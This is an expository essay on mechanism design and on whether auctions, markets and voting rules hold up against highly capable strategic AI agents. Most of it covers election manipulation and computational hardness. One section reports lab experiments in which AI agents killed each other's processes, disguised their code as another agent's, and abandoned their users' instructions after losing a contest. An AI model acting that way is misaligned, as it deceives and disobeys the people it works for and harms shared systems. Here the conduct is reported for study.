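# Do Markets, Auctions and Voting Rules Survive Participants with Superhuman Strategic Ability?

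## What would it mean for an institution to survive better strategists?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who will pursue their own interests under them. A mechanism is any such set of rules. Participants submit reports, bids or votes, and the rules turn these into an outcome and, where money changes hands, payments. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives elections, markets, auctions and government policy as the classic examples. Much the same difficulty arises in all of them: the designer has to ask participants for their private preferences, and a participant may do better by lying.

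Under some rules nobody gains by lying, while under others lying benefits whoever calculates furthest ahead or best predicts what everyone else will do. Some of the rules that reward lying seem to work tolerably only because people are not very good at either skill. AI agents, programs that act for a person or firm with little supervision, may be better at both. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of what such agents could do to markets, reports that they already shop and negotiate, though imperfectly.

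### An auction and an election

The economist William Vickrey devised a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose one painting is for sale and Anna values it at 100. If the best rival bid is 80 and she bids 100, she wins, pays 80 and comes out 20 ahead. Any other bid above 80 gives the same result, and a bid below 80 loses her the painting. If the best rival bid is 120, bidding 100 loses and costs her nothing, and she could win only by paying 120 for something worth 100 to her. Anna's bid affects whether she wins, but if she does win, the best rival bid sets the price. She therefore doesn't need to know anything about her rivals, and even a far better strategist who valued the painting at 100 could do no better than to bid 100.

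*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes an election with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. Under the plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 will vote for a and voter 2 for b. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, all three candidates tie and a, her least favourite, wins. If she votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one. Voter 3 benefits here from strategic skill, or at least from information, since she has to know or suspect how the other two will vote.

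### The terms

Both cases are games in the economist's sense, because what is best for one participant depends on what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives a purer example, in which a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The safest bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer has a reason to wait there, which gives the fugitive a reason to cross elsewhere, and so on.

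A mechanism is strategy-proof, or truthful, if reporting one's true preferences is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but plurality voting with three candidates is not. Manipulation means misreporting one's preferences to get a better outcome. The term implies no blame, and most people would call voter 3's manipulation sensible.

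A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Its outcome can still be bad. Suppose all three voters like c best, but each expects the other two to vote for a, and all three vote for a. If one voter switched to c, a would still win two to one. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though every voter prefers c. Conitzer and Walsh list bad equilibria of this sort among the real costs of strategic voting.

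In a repeated game, the same participants meet repeatedly and can react to what happened earlier. Imagine two petrol stations on one road. If both charge a high price, each earns 50 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns 90 that day, but then the other cuts its price too and both earn 10 a day. A station that competes for only one day earns more by undercutting. Over a month, undercutting earns it 40 more on the first day and 40 less on every later day, so both owners may keep the price high without ever speaking to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion.

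The last term, NP-hard, comes from computer science and describes a problem at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a method that is fast on all inputs. Under plurality, you can easily work out whether your ballot can elect a given candidate by adding a vote for her and counting. Under the single transferable vote (also called instant-runoff voting), each round of counting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. According to Conitzer and Walsh, Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that the same problem is NP-hard under this rule. A voter could try all six possible rankings of three candidates, but 20 candidates can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and nobody knows a shortcut that works quickly in every case. A shortcut may still work quickly in most elections, because NP-hardness describes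 only the worst case, and hard elections could be rare.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

For most purposes, nobody can write a voting rule with the virtues of Anna's auction. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance or restricting how voters may rank the candidates. If at least three candidates can each win under some set of ballots, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or in some election, some voter does better by misreporting their ranking.

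The Borda count shows the theorem at work. With four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah uses these ballots in his lecture slides:

| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3, honest | Voter 3, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | b | a | a |
| 2 | a | a | b | c |
| 1 | c | c | c | d |
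| 0 | d | d | d | b |

When all three voters are honest, b beats a by 8 points to 7. Voter 3 prefers a and ranks b last, despite not thinking b is the worst of the four. This takes two points from b, so a wins by 7 to 6. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method in the 18th century, reportedly answered this complaint by saying that his scheme was only for honest men.

Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions allows rules that are strategy-proof. If only two candidates can win, simple majority voting is strategy-proof. If chance is allowed, officials can draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. No voter can do better than voting honestly under this rule, though a candidate with 2% support wins 2% of the time. If the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options nearer their own favourite, choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof. Suppose three committee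 members want tax rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and the rule picks the middle figure. The member who wants 40% gains nothing by asking for 90%, because the median stays at 20%, and asking for 15% would lower the result to 15%. But as Conitzer and Walsh remark, nobody can make voters' preferences fall along a line when they do not.

Changing the form of the ballot does not avoid the problem. Gibbard derived the voting result from a broader one about game forms, which are games before anyone has attached values to the outcomes. He showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The auction avoids this limit because its designer assumes that bidders care only about getting the painting and about money, which rules out most of the preferences that cause trouble in elections.

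The theorem proves only that a profitable lie exists in at least one situation. It doesn't show how often one exists, how much the liar must know about the other ballots, or how long the lie takes to find. A voting rule that can be manipulated in theory might still be safe in practice if these obstacles are high enough, though they may not stop a machine.

### Three kinds of institution

Institutions differ in what they need to work well. In some, called truthful or strategy-proof, each participant does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. Second-price auctions and majority votes between two options are examples. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 as a way of matching two groups such as workers and employers, is strategy-proof only for the side that makes the proposals.

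Other institutions work only if participants reach a particular equilibrium. In the more familiar sealed auction, where the winner pays their own bid, nobody should bid their full value, because winning at that price gains them nothing. Suppose Anna values the painting at 100 and Ben values it at 80. If both bid half their value, Anna wins with 50 against 40, and the painting goes to the person who wants it more. But if Anna bids 45 because she expects Ben to bid 40, and Ben actually bids 50, he wins even though she values the painting more. Price competition also depends on which equilibrium is reached. The two petrol stations have a low-price equilibrium and a high-price one, and motorists benefit only from the low-price one.

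A third group of institutions works because participants fall short of the best strategy. Elections by single transferable vote would belong here if voters stayed honest because manipulations are hard to compute. Job applications are a more familiar example. A tailored cover letter used to be decent evidence of interest because it took an evening to write, so applicants wrote few. Shahidi and colleagues warn that once AI agents write the letters, employers may receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. But some shortfalls don't deserve protection. Phone companies profit from customers who misjudge how much they will call and choose the wrong contract. An agent that chose correctly would end that profit, and most people would consider that an improvement in the market.

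Whether these labels apply to a rule depends on its setting. If the same five dealers attend a second-price auction every week, they are playing a repeated game and could take turns winning at low prices. The proof that Anna should bid 100 covers only a single sale, so it does not rule this out.

### What a better strategist can do

"Superhuman strategic ability" covers several abilities that threaten different institutions, and an agent may have one without the others. Much of the 2026 evidence on what current systems can do comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic had groups of its Claude models work together or against each other. These were laboratory experiments with one company's models, so they are better evidence that a behaviour is possible than of how common it will be.

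Computation is the ability to find the best move once the facts are known. The closest example in Anthropic's experiments is a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, where a team of 45 agents running on the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws and a team running on Opus 4.8 found 41. Finding a flaw in code resembles finding a winning ballot in that both are searches for a move the designer overlooked, though the tasks differ. Faster computation lets a manipulator work out winning ballots in more elections, but it doesn't make the worst cases easy, because NP-hardness applies to machines too.

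The fugitive at the bridges needs to predict what another agent will do, and current models are uneven at reasoning about other agents. In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to translate, each into a different language, and told none of them about the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, as the agents locked each other out or killed each other's processes. Anthropic attributes this to a failure to consider what the others were trying to do. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. A second test spread the decisive facts among four agents, so that each had to recognise that it had information the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups of the other models.

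Constant monitoring and speed are the abilities AI systems most clearly have already. An agent does not get bored and can hold many negotiations at once. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. When Anthropic had agents compete for slots on a shared computer system, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent had a reason to ask more often, but together their requests clogged the system they were competing to use.

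Binding commitment means giving up one's own options in a way that others can see. In the standard story, the Spanish conqueror Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat and the Aztecs would know it. Software may be able to commit itself more easily. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites work on agents that can read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. When people play it once, betrayal is the only equilibrium. But a program can contain the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise betray", and when both players submit that program, neither gains by submitting a different one. There is little evidence that present systems do anything like this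 unprompted. In several of the translation conflicts, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest and the losers gave way, abandoning their users' instructions. Anthropic calls the contest a commitment device, but nothing appears to have forced the losers to honour it.

The remaining power is the ability to act through many copies or identities. One person with a thousand accounts can pose as a thousand voters or bidders, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Shahidi and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to detect as agents get better at passing for people. Some agents in the translation conflict disguised their own code as another agent's. Copies also tend to act alike without planning to. In one of Anthropic's runs, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their branch of a shared project. This similarity could help copies coordinate, and groups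 of three to eight agents selling the same product did settle on matching prices. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would have left them better off, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment and did badly.

### What counts as surviving

An institution survives better strategists if it still produces the outcome that justifies having it as each of these powers grows. It can survive even if participants manipulate it. Everyone shades their bids in a pay-your-bid auction, for example, and the painting can still go to whoever values it most. That outcome, called efficiency, is usually what justifies an auction. For an election, the outcome is fair representation, meaning that the result reflects what voters want and nobody's vote counts for more because they are better at gaming the count. For a market, it is competitive prices, close to those of the one-period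 Nash equilibrium. Economists call higher prices supra-competitive, whether or not collusion is the cause.

The powers need separate treatment because most guarantees hold against some and not others. In a strategy-proof auction, better computation and prediction don't help a bidder, because no bid does better than the honest one. But strategy-proofness doesn't protect against two bidders who can bind themselves to a deal. In the petrol station example, faster responses weaken competition. If a rival responds to a price cut within a minute instead of the next morning, the gain from undercutting falls from 40 to about 0.03, which leaves little reason to undercut.

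The harm also depends on who can manipulate well. If only some voters can, the others cast less effective votes. Giving everyone the ability removes that unfairness, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that voters still waste effort on manipulation and nobody learns how popular the candidates really were. Elections start out the most vulnerable. Once three candidates can win, no acceptable deterministic rule makes honest voting the best strategy in every case, so any protection has to come from the difficulty of finding a profitable lie or of learning enough about the other ballots to use it.

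## Can computational hardness keep voters from manipulating an election?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves designers with voting rules under which some voter can gain by lying in some election. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed accepting this and choosing a rule under which working out the lie takes too long. The rule must still be easy to run so that officials can count the votes. Bartholdi and colleagues compared this aim to cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended reader to decode but hard for an eavesdropper.

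They gave their manipulator every advantage except unlimited computing time, including knowledge of how everyone else has voted, which a real voter almost never has. They chose this assumption because it is the most cautious. If a rule is safe only while voters don't know each other's plans, a good poll can give them the information they need to manipulate it.

### The manipulation problem

In the manipulation problem, all voters but one have cast their ballots. The last voter has seen every ballot, knows the voting rule and wants a particular candidate to win. The problem is to decide whether she can cast any ballot that elects that candidate. Her true ranking of the candidates doesn't affect the answer. If she wants the best result available to her, she can solve the problem for her first choice, then her second, and so on down her list, so with 20 candidates she needs to solve it at most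 20 times.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a method takes m² steps for m candidates, doubling the number of candidates quadruples the work. Trying every possible ranking is not efficient, since going from 20 candidates to 21 multiplies the work by 21. Testing any one ballot is quick because the voter only has to run the count with that ballot included, as Endriss (2009) points out for the single transferable vote in *Complexity of Voting*. Any difficulty lies in knowing which ballots to test.

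### A greedy algorithm that beats most rules

For many familiar rules there is no difficulty. Bartholdi and colleagues found a simple procedure that fills in the manipulator's ballot from the top down and never revises a choice. Computer scientists call such procedures greedy. Here it is at work on a Borda count with four candidates. Five voters have already voted:

| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
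|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | c | a | a | d |
| 2 | c | b | d | b | c |
| 1 | a | d | b | c | b |
| 0 | d | a | c | d | a |

So far b has 9 points, c has 8, a has 7 and d has 6. Voter 6 likes a best, then b, then c, then d. If she votes honestly, b beats a by 11 points to 10. She wants a to win without a tie and proceeds as follows.

1. She puts a first. That brings a to 10 points, whatever she does with the rest of the ballot.
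2. Second place is worth 2 points. It would take b to 11 and c to 10, so neither can go there. It takes d only to 8, so d goes second.
3. Third place is worth 1 point. It would take b to 10, level with a. It takes c to 9, so c goes third.
4. That leaves b in last place, still on 9.

Her ballot reads a, d, c, b, and a wins with 10 points against 9 for b, 9 for c and 8 for d. She had to rank d, her least favourite, second, which was safe because d was too far behind to catch a. If she had wanted d to win instead, the procedure would have stopped at the second step. Ranking d first would give d 9 points, but second place would lift a to 9, c to 10 or b to 11. Any of them would tie or beat d, so she would know that no ballot makes d the outright winner.

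She never has to go back and try a different order. Suppose the procedure got stuck with b and c still to place, even though some winning ballot existed. One of the two, say b, ranks above the other on that winning ballot, so b has at least c below it there and still does not catch a. If the voter now put b in the next free place on her own ballot, only c would be below it, so b would score no more than on the winning ballot, while a, at the top, would score no less. So b could go there without catching a, which means the procedure was not stuck.

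This argument requires a voting rule to meet two conditions. The candidate with the highest score must win, and a ballot's effect on a candidate's score must depend only on which candidates it ranks below that candidate, with the score never falling when more are ranked below. Plurality and Borda meet both conditions. So does the veto rule, under which each voter names one candidate to reject and the candidate with the fewest rejections wins. Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by its head-to-head wins minus its losses, and the maximin rule, which scores each candidate by its support in its worst head-to-head contest, also meet them. Combining rules doesn't prevent manipulation. Bartholdi and colleagues note that a third of the Borda score plus a fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score is just as easy to manipulate. With 20 candidates, the procedure needs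 fewer than 400 trial placements.

### Two rules that defeat it

Copeland's rule often produces ties. Chess federations have long broken them with a method that Bartholdi and colleagues call second-order Copeland. The winner is the tied candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total Copeland score, so beating strong opponents counts for more than beating weak ones.

This small change makes the greedy procedure fail. In the Borda example, once voter 6 had put d second, nothing she did lower down could alter the score of d or of a. Under second-order Copeland, the order of the candidates lower down affects who wins the head-to-head contests between them. That changes their Copeland scores, and so the tie-break scores of everyone who has beaten them. Whether the voter can safely put b second therefore depends on the part of the ballot she has not yet filled in.

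To prove that no other efficient procedure is likely to work either, Bartholdi and colleagues constructed elections in which candidate a ties for first place with several rivals and a tie-break decides the winner. Some minor candidates are paired in contests that are level before the manipulator casts the last ballot, which settles them all. Each rival has beaten three of the minor candidates and trails a by three points on the tie-break. If all three win their undecided contests, the rival draws level with a. The manipulator must therefore pick a winner in every pair so that, for each rival, at least one of those three candidates loses.

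Choosing a winner in each pair amounts to setting a list of variables to true or false, and each rival represents a condition on three of them, so the manipulator is solving a form of satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. With 60 pairs, she has more than a billion billion combinations to choose from. Bartholdi and colleagues add that a chess team can face the same problem when it works out which last-round results would win it a tournament on tie-breaks.

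Few electorates would adopt second-order Copeland, so the more important result is Bartholdi and Orlin's for the single transferable vote, which is used in real elections. An example shows why the greedy procedure fails there too. Of 20 voters, 8 rank c first, 6 rank a first and c second, and 6 rank b first and a second. A 21st voter wants c to win, and ties again go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If she ranks c first, c has 9 votes, and a and b have 6 each. Candidate b loses the tie and is eliminated, b's ballots pass to a, and a beats c by 12 to 9. If she ranks b first and c second, c has 8 votes, b has 7 and a has 6, so a is eliminated. The six ballots for a pass to c, and c beats b by 14 to 7.

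The greedy procedure starts by ranking the voter's favourite first, which here loses the election. The voter does better by keeping a weak candidate in for one round so that a more dangerous one is eliminated. In a count with many rounds, each such rescue changes who is eliminated, and therefore where ballots transfer and who is at risk next. Bartholdi and Orlin showed that finding the right sequence of rescues is NP-hard even for one voter with one ordinary vote.

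### Elections with few candidates

All these proofs let the number of candidates grow without limit, but most real elections have only a handful. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang asked how much protection remains when the number of candidates is small and fixed.

In practice, computational hardness does not stop a single voter who knows the other ballots from manipulating an election. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, and she can test them all. With more candidates, manipulating the single transferable vote still takes less computation than the number of rankings suggests. Conitzer and colleagues wrote an algorithm that follows the elimination rounds and considers two possibilities only when her vote could save the candidate about to be eliminated. If she saves that candidate, her ballot is committed until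 the candidate leaves, so she cannot choose again immediately. As a result, each extra candidate multiplies the work by only about 1.62. For ten candidates, the work grows by a factor of less than 123, compared with 3.6 million possible rankings. For 20, the factor is about 15,000, compared with 2.4 quintillion rankings. The growth is still exponential, as expected for an NP-hard problem, and 100 candidates would be out of reach if every round offered a choice, but few ballots list that many.

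Manipulation is also easy to compute for a coalition of voters with equal votes, because the result depends only on how many members cast each kind of ballot. A hundred voters choosing among the 6 rankings of three candidates could fill in their ballots in 6^100 ways, a number with 78 digits, but these produce only about 97 million different tallies. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of tallies grows as a fixed power of the coalition's size, so a computer can check them all.

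Both shortcuts fail when coalition members' votes have different weights, as when shareholders vote in proportion to their shares or a disciplined party in parliament casts all its votes as one bloc. It then matters who casts which ballot, and the coalition may have to divide its weight precisely.

### The veto rule and the partition problem

Suppose a coalition wants candidate a to win a three-candidate election under the veto rule. The other voters have cast vetoes with a total weight of 5, all against a. The coalition's five members have weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and each will veto either b or c. For a to win outright, b and c must each receive more than 5, which means at least 6. The coalition's weights total 12, so it must split them exactly in half. If the two members with weight 3 veto b and the three with weight 2 veto c, a wins with 5 vetoes against 6 each for b and c.

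Now suppose the coalition has four members with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2. The total is again 12, but no group of members adds up to 6, because the member with weight 5 makes 5 alone and at least 7 with anyone else. The best split is 5 against 7, which leaves one rival tied with a, so the coalition fails if a tie does not count as a win.

Conitzer and Walsh remove the dependence on ties by doubling the coalition's weights and setting the total weight of vetoes against candidate a at 11. The coalition's weights are then 10, 6, 4 and 4, and a wins only if each rival receives vetoes weighing at least 12. The closest the coalition can get to an even split is 10 and 14, so the rival with 10 beats a outright.

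The partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. It has been known to be NP-hard since 1972. The election proof turns any list with an even total W into a veto election in which the coalition's weights are twice the numbers in the list and a starts with vetoes of weight W − 1. The coalition can elect a exactly when the list splits evenly. Anyone with a fast method for manipulating every weighted veto election could therefore solve every partition problem fast, and nobody knows how to do that.

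The protection is weaker than one might expect from the term NP-hard. Conitzer and Walsh point out that partition is hard only when the numbers are large. If they are small, a computer can keep a list of the totals reachable so far and extend it one member at a time. With weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, the list starts as 0, then becomes 0 and 5, then 0, 3, 5 and 8. After all four members it holds ten totals, none of them 6, which is half the coalition's total weight. The list never has more entries than the total weight plus one. In a parliament with 700 seats, that is at most 701 entries, which a computer handles instantly however many parties join the coalition. The problem would become difficult only if the coalition were large and its members' weights ran to many digits.

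Conitzer and colleagues worked out for each of the common rules how many candidates it takes before a weighted coalition faces an NP-hard problem. They also looked at coalitions that only want to stop a particular candidate from winning:

| Rule | Electing a chosen candidate is NP-hard from | Stopping a chosen candidate is NP-hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | never | never |
| Knockout with a known bracket | never | never |
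| Copeland, maximin | 4 candidates | never |
| Borda, veto | 3 candidates | never |
| Single transferable vote, plurality with a run-off | 3 candidates | 3 candidates |

Stopping a candidate is usually easier than electing one because the coalition has few sensible plans. Under a scoring rule such as Borda, all members can rank the disliked candidate last and the same rival first, then check whether this works for any choice of rival. With four candidates, that takes at most three attempts. Under the single transferable vote, the coalition may have to divide its weight between two rivals to get the disliked candidate eliminated early, which is again the partition problem. Plurality, the most widely known rule, gives no computational protection against a coalition trying to elect a candidate or stop one.

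The knockout rule pairs candidates off in a bracket, with a majority vote deciding each match. A coalition that knows the bracket can easily work out whom it can elect by reasoning backwards from the final. If officials draw the bracket at random after the votes are in, maximising a candidate's chance of winning becomes NP-hard once there are seven or more candidates. Conitzer and colleagues describe another way to add hardness on purpose. A preliminary round of head-to-head contests removes half the field, and the usual rule is then applied to the rest. This makes most common rules NP-hard or harder for a single voter to manipulate, but only when there are many candidates.

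With many candidates, manipulation can be computationally hard even for two voters whose votes carry equal weight. One voter can manipulate a Borda count with the greedy procedure, but Conitzer and Walsh report that the problem is NP-hard for two. Each of the two ballots must assign every score exactly once, and together they must keep every rival below the favourite. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, report the same for pairs of manipulators under most versions of Copeland's rule, which differ in how many points a drawn contest earns. This protection is awkward for designers because manipulation remains easy for a voter acting alone.

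### How much protection the authors claimed

Bartholdi and colleagues claimed to have found a reasonable voting rule that lets officials determine the winner quickly and that no known efficient method can always manipulate. The rule treats all voters alike and elects any candidate who beats every other head to head. They did not claim that it would be hard to manipulate in most elections. They would have preferred a rule that is dependably hard to manipulate, as a good cipher is dependably hard to break, but thought the complexity theory of the time could not prove that a rule had this property. They relied instead on practical experience that NP-hard problems are difficult. The approach also assumes that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, which nobody has proved.

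They raised most of the obvious objections themselves and conceded them. Real elections might be small enough for brute force to work. Voters' preferences might follow patterns that make a successful manipulation easy to find. Someone might also find a shortcut that usually succeeds, which they agreed would weaken the practical value of their idea. To the complaint that hard elections might be rare, they answered that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same gap. That answer is logically fair, but it gives a designer little comfort, because a manipulator who fails only in contrived elections still succeeds in ordinary ones.

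Conitzer and colleagues called NP-hardness only a weak guarantee. Faliszewski and colleagues defended the worst-case results as a necessary first step, since a rule must be hard to manipulate in some cases before it can be hard to manipulate in most. But later work on typical elections has strengthened doubts about whether hardness protects elections, enough that Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, turned from preventing manipulation to detecting it afterwards.

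Researchers considered software agents early on and drew opposite conclusions about them. Faliszewski and colleagues justified relying on NP-hardness partly on the grounds that software agents lack both human intuition and the power to solve NP-hard problems. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, worried that once an expert has written a good voting algorithm, any number of agents can run copies of it, including agents that represent unsophisticated voters. Their worry seems better founded. A machine doesn't need to solve every NP-hard problem to manipulate the elections it encounters. Under plurality, Borda or Copeland, a single informed voter doesn't face an NP-hard problem at all, and the only computational obstacle was that people rarely bothered to do the calculations.

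## How often is a hard-to-manipulate voting rule hard in practice?

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst inputs, so a theorist can prove it with a single family of elections, however contrived. The proof for the veto rule uses only elections in which the coalition has to split its weight exactly in half, and it doesn't show how often such elections occur. A method that fails in one election in a million doesn't solve the problem in the theorist's sense, but it would still be useful to a manipulator.

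A voting rule gives real protection only if it is hard to manipulate in most elections. It can't be hard to manipulate in every election, because a manipulator could always work out the answers for a few elections in advance. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, asked whether a rule could be hard to manipulate in, say, 99% of elections, and concluded that no sensible rule is likely to be.

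### Elections with two possible winners

Their algorithm requires only that the coalition can run the count. The coalition fills in its ballots arbitrarily and notes the winner, *a*. Then, for each other candidate in turn, it ranks that candidate first and *a* last on all its ballots and counts again, stopping as soon as anyone other than *a* wins. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 20 counts under any voting rule, even if the members' votes have different weights.

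The algorithm always finds every candidate the coalition can elect if the election meets two conditions. The first is weak monotonicity: for any two candidates a and b, if the coalition can elect b, then a must lose when everyone in the coalition ranks b first and a last. The second is that the coalition can make either of exactly two candidates win. So if 90% of the manipulable elections under some rule meet both conditions, at most 10% of them can be hard to manipulate.

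Single transferable vote sometimes breaks the first condition. In the 21-voter example above, the last voter could elect c only by ranking b first. When she ranked c first, a won even if she put a last. The algorithm still finds her winning ballot when it tries b, but only by luck. The hard veto elections break the second condition. If a has 5 vetoes, b and c have none and the coalition holds 12, the coalition can elect b by vetoing only c, or c by vetoing only b, but it is hard to find out whether it can also elect a.

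Conitzer and Sandholm argue that most elections meet both conditions. Ranking a candidate higher should normally help her, since ballots would otherwise lose their meaning. And as the electorate grows, so do the gaps between candidates' scores, which makes near ties between two leaders unusual and near ties among three much rarer. They tested this on 1,000 random manipulable elections for each setting. In most settings there was a true order of merit, and voters tended to rank any given pair of candidates correctly, with probability 0.6. With three candidates and one manipulator, the share of elections meeting both conditions approached 100% under every common rule as the number of other voters grew. With completely random ballots, the share still exceeded 70%. With five candidates, only single transferable vote fell short, partly because the test for that rule was very conservative.

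A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions, but the alternatives are unattractive. One could count a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem, but that would always make honest voting hard as well as manipulation. Using a rule whose winner is hard to compute doesn't help, because officials need a program that counts the votes in reasonable time, and manipulators can run the same program. A more serious option is to pick two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategy-proof, so it doesn't rely on manipulation being hard to compute. But with 20 candidates, one who would beat all the others head to head wins only a tenth of the time.

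### Elections chosen to be hard

Any claim about how often manipulation is hard depends on which elections count as typical. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to get round this by testing an algorithm on a distribution that favours hard elections, in the hope that a method that succeeds there will succeed almost anywhere. They called it a junta distribution, because a few powerful cases stand in for all the rest. It has to meet five conditions:

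- The manipulation problem must remain NP-hard on the elections the distribution includes.
- Elections the coalition can win and elections it can't must both be reasonably common, so that a program that always answers "yes" often fails.
- Each election must have either zero probability or a probability above a set minimum, which may be exponentially small.
- The distribution must treat all the rival candidates alike.
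- The coalition must never be able to win by casting identical ballots.

Their algorithm extends the greedy procedure from one voter to many. Members vote one after another, and each ranks the coalition's candidate first and the currently strongest rival last. In the veto election where a has 5 vetoes and the coalition's weights are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the members veto b, c, b, c and b in turn, so b ends with 7 vetoes and c with 5. This leaves a tied with c, although an even split of 6 and 6 would have let a win outright. If a had started with 4 vetoes, the split of 7 and 5 would also have been enough for a to win.

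The algorithm fails only when a rough split isn't good enough, and such elections are rare even under the junta distribution that Procaccia and Rosenschein built. For three candidates, they prove that the failure rate is at most roughly 4 divided by the number of coalition members, or about 4% for a coalition of 100. The result covers scoring rules such as Borda and veto with a fixed number of candidates, but not single transferable vote. Nobody has proved that success on a junta distribution carries over to other distributions.

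In *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) found that the first three conditions, which Procaccia and Rosenschein meant to apply beyond voting, are too weak on their own. For satisfiability, a distribution can meet all three while putting nearly all its weight on two trivial formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and spreading the rest over all other formulas. A program that recognises those two formulas then succeeds almost every time, but this is no evidence that satisfiability is easy. Erdélyi and colleagues add that Procaccia and Rosenschein never claimed the three conditions would be enough outside voting.

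They also object to the term "average-case complexity". A true average-case result limits the average running time of an algorithm that is always right, and showing that a heuristic is usually right doesn't establish such a limit. Suppose the heuristic answers within a second in all but one election in a million, and settling each exception takes 10¹⁵ seconds. The average is then a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The distinction matters to complexity theorists and to anyone who has to get every case right. But a manipulator can vote honestly in the exceptions, so for the designer of an election, an algorithm that is usually right is almost as bad as one that is always right.

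### How many elections can a single voter manipulate?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying in at least one election, and such elections could be extremely rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) gives a stronger guarantee for elections with three candidates. Suppose every voter casts a random ballot, with all rankings equally likely, and then one randomly chosen voter swaps hers for another random one. Under any rule that treats the candidates alike, the swap benefits her with a probability of at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters and ε is the share of all possible ballot combinations whose outcome would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship. Friedgut and colleagues point out that this result has no bearing on computation,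 because a voter ranking three candidates has only six rankings to try.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more candidates. If a rule treats the q candidates alike and ballots are random, the share of elections that some voter can manipulate is at least

ε² / (10⁴ × n³ × q³⁰).

The proof treats every possible combination of ballots as a point and joins it to the points that differ in one voter's ballot. The voting rule divides these points into regions according to who wins. Where only two regions meet, voters may have no reason to lie, since a choice between two candidates can be strategy-proof. But there are at least four regions of equal size, so their borders must meet in many places. Wherever three regions meet, the original theorem applies to the few ballots involved and shows that some voter can gain by lying at a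 nearby point, so counting these places gives the bound.

The theorem limits how fast manipulable elections can become rare. Cryptographers want an attacker's chance of success to fall exponentially as a cipher's key gets longer, and the theorem rules out a comparable decline for voting. Doubling the number of voters cuts the guaranteed share of manipulable elections by a factor of 8, and doubling the number of candidates cuts it by a factor of about a billion, but this decline is still polynomial rather than exponential. Isaksson and colleagues also show that a computer can find manipulations efficiently by trial and error, repeatedly picking a random voter and shuffling four neighbouring candidates on her ballot. Computational hardness therefore can't completely prevent manipulation as elections grow.

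For an actual committee, the bound guarantees very little. With 100 voters, 4 candidates and ε = 0.1, it implies only that at least about 10⁻³⁰ of elections are manipulable. Another bound in the same paper, which is stronger for fewer than 20 candidates, raises that minimum to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true share can be far higher. Under plurality with the same numbers and random ballots, a rough calculation suggests that some voter could manipulate about one election in five.

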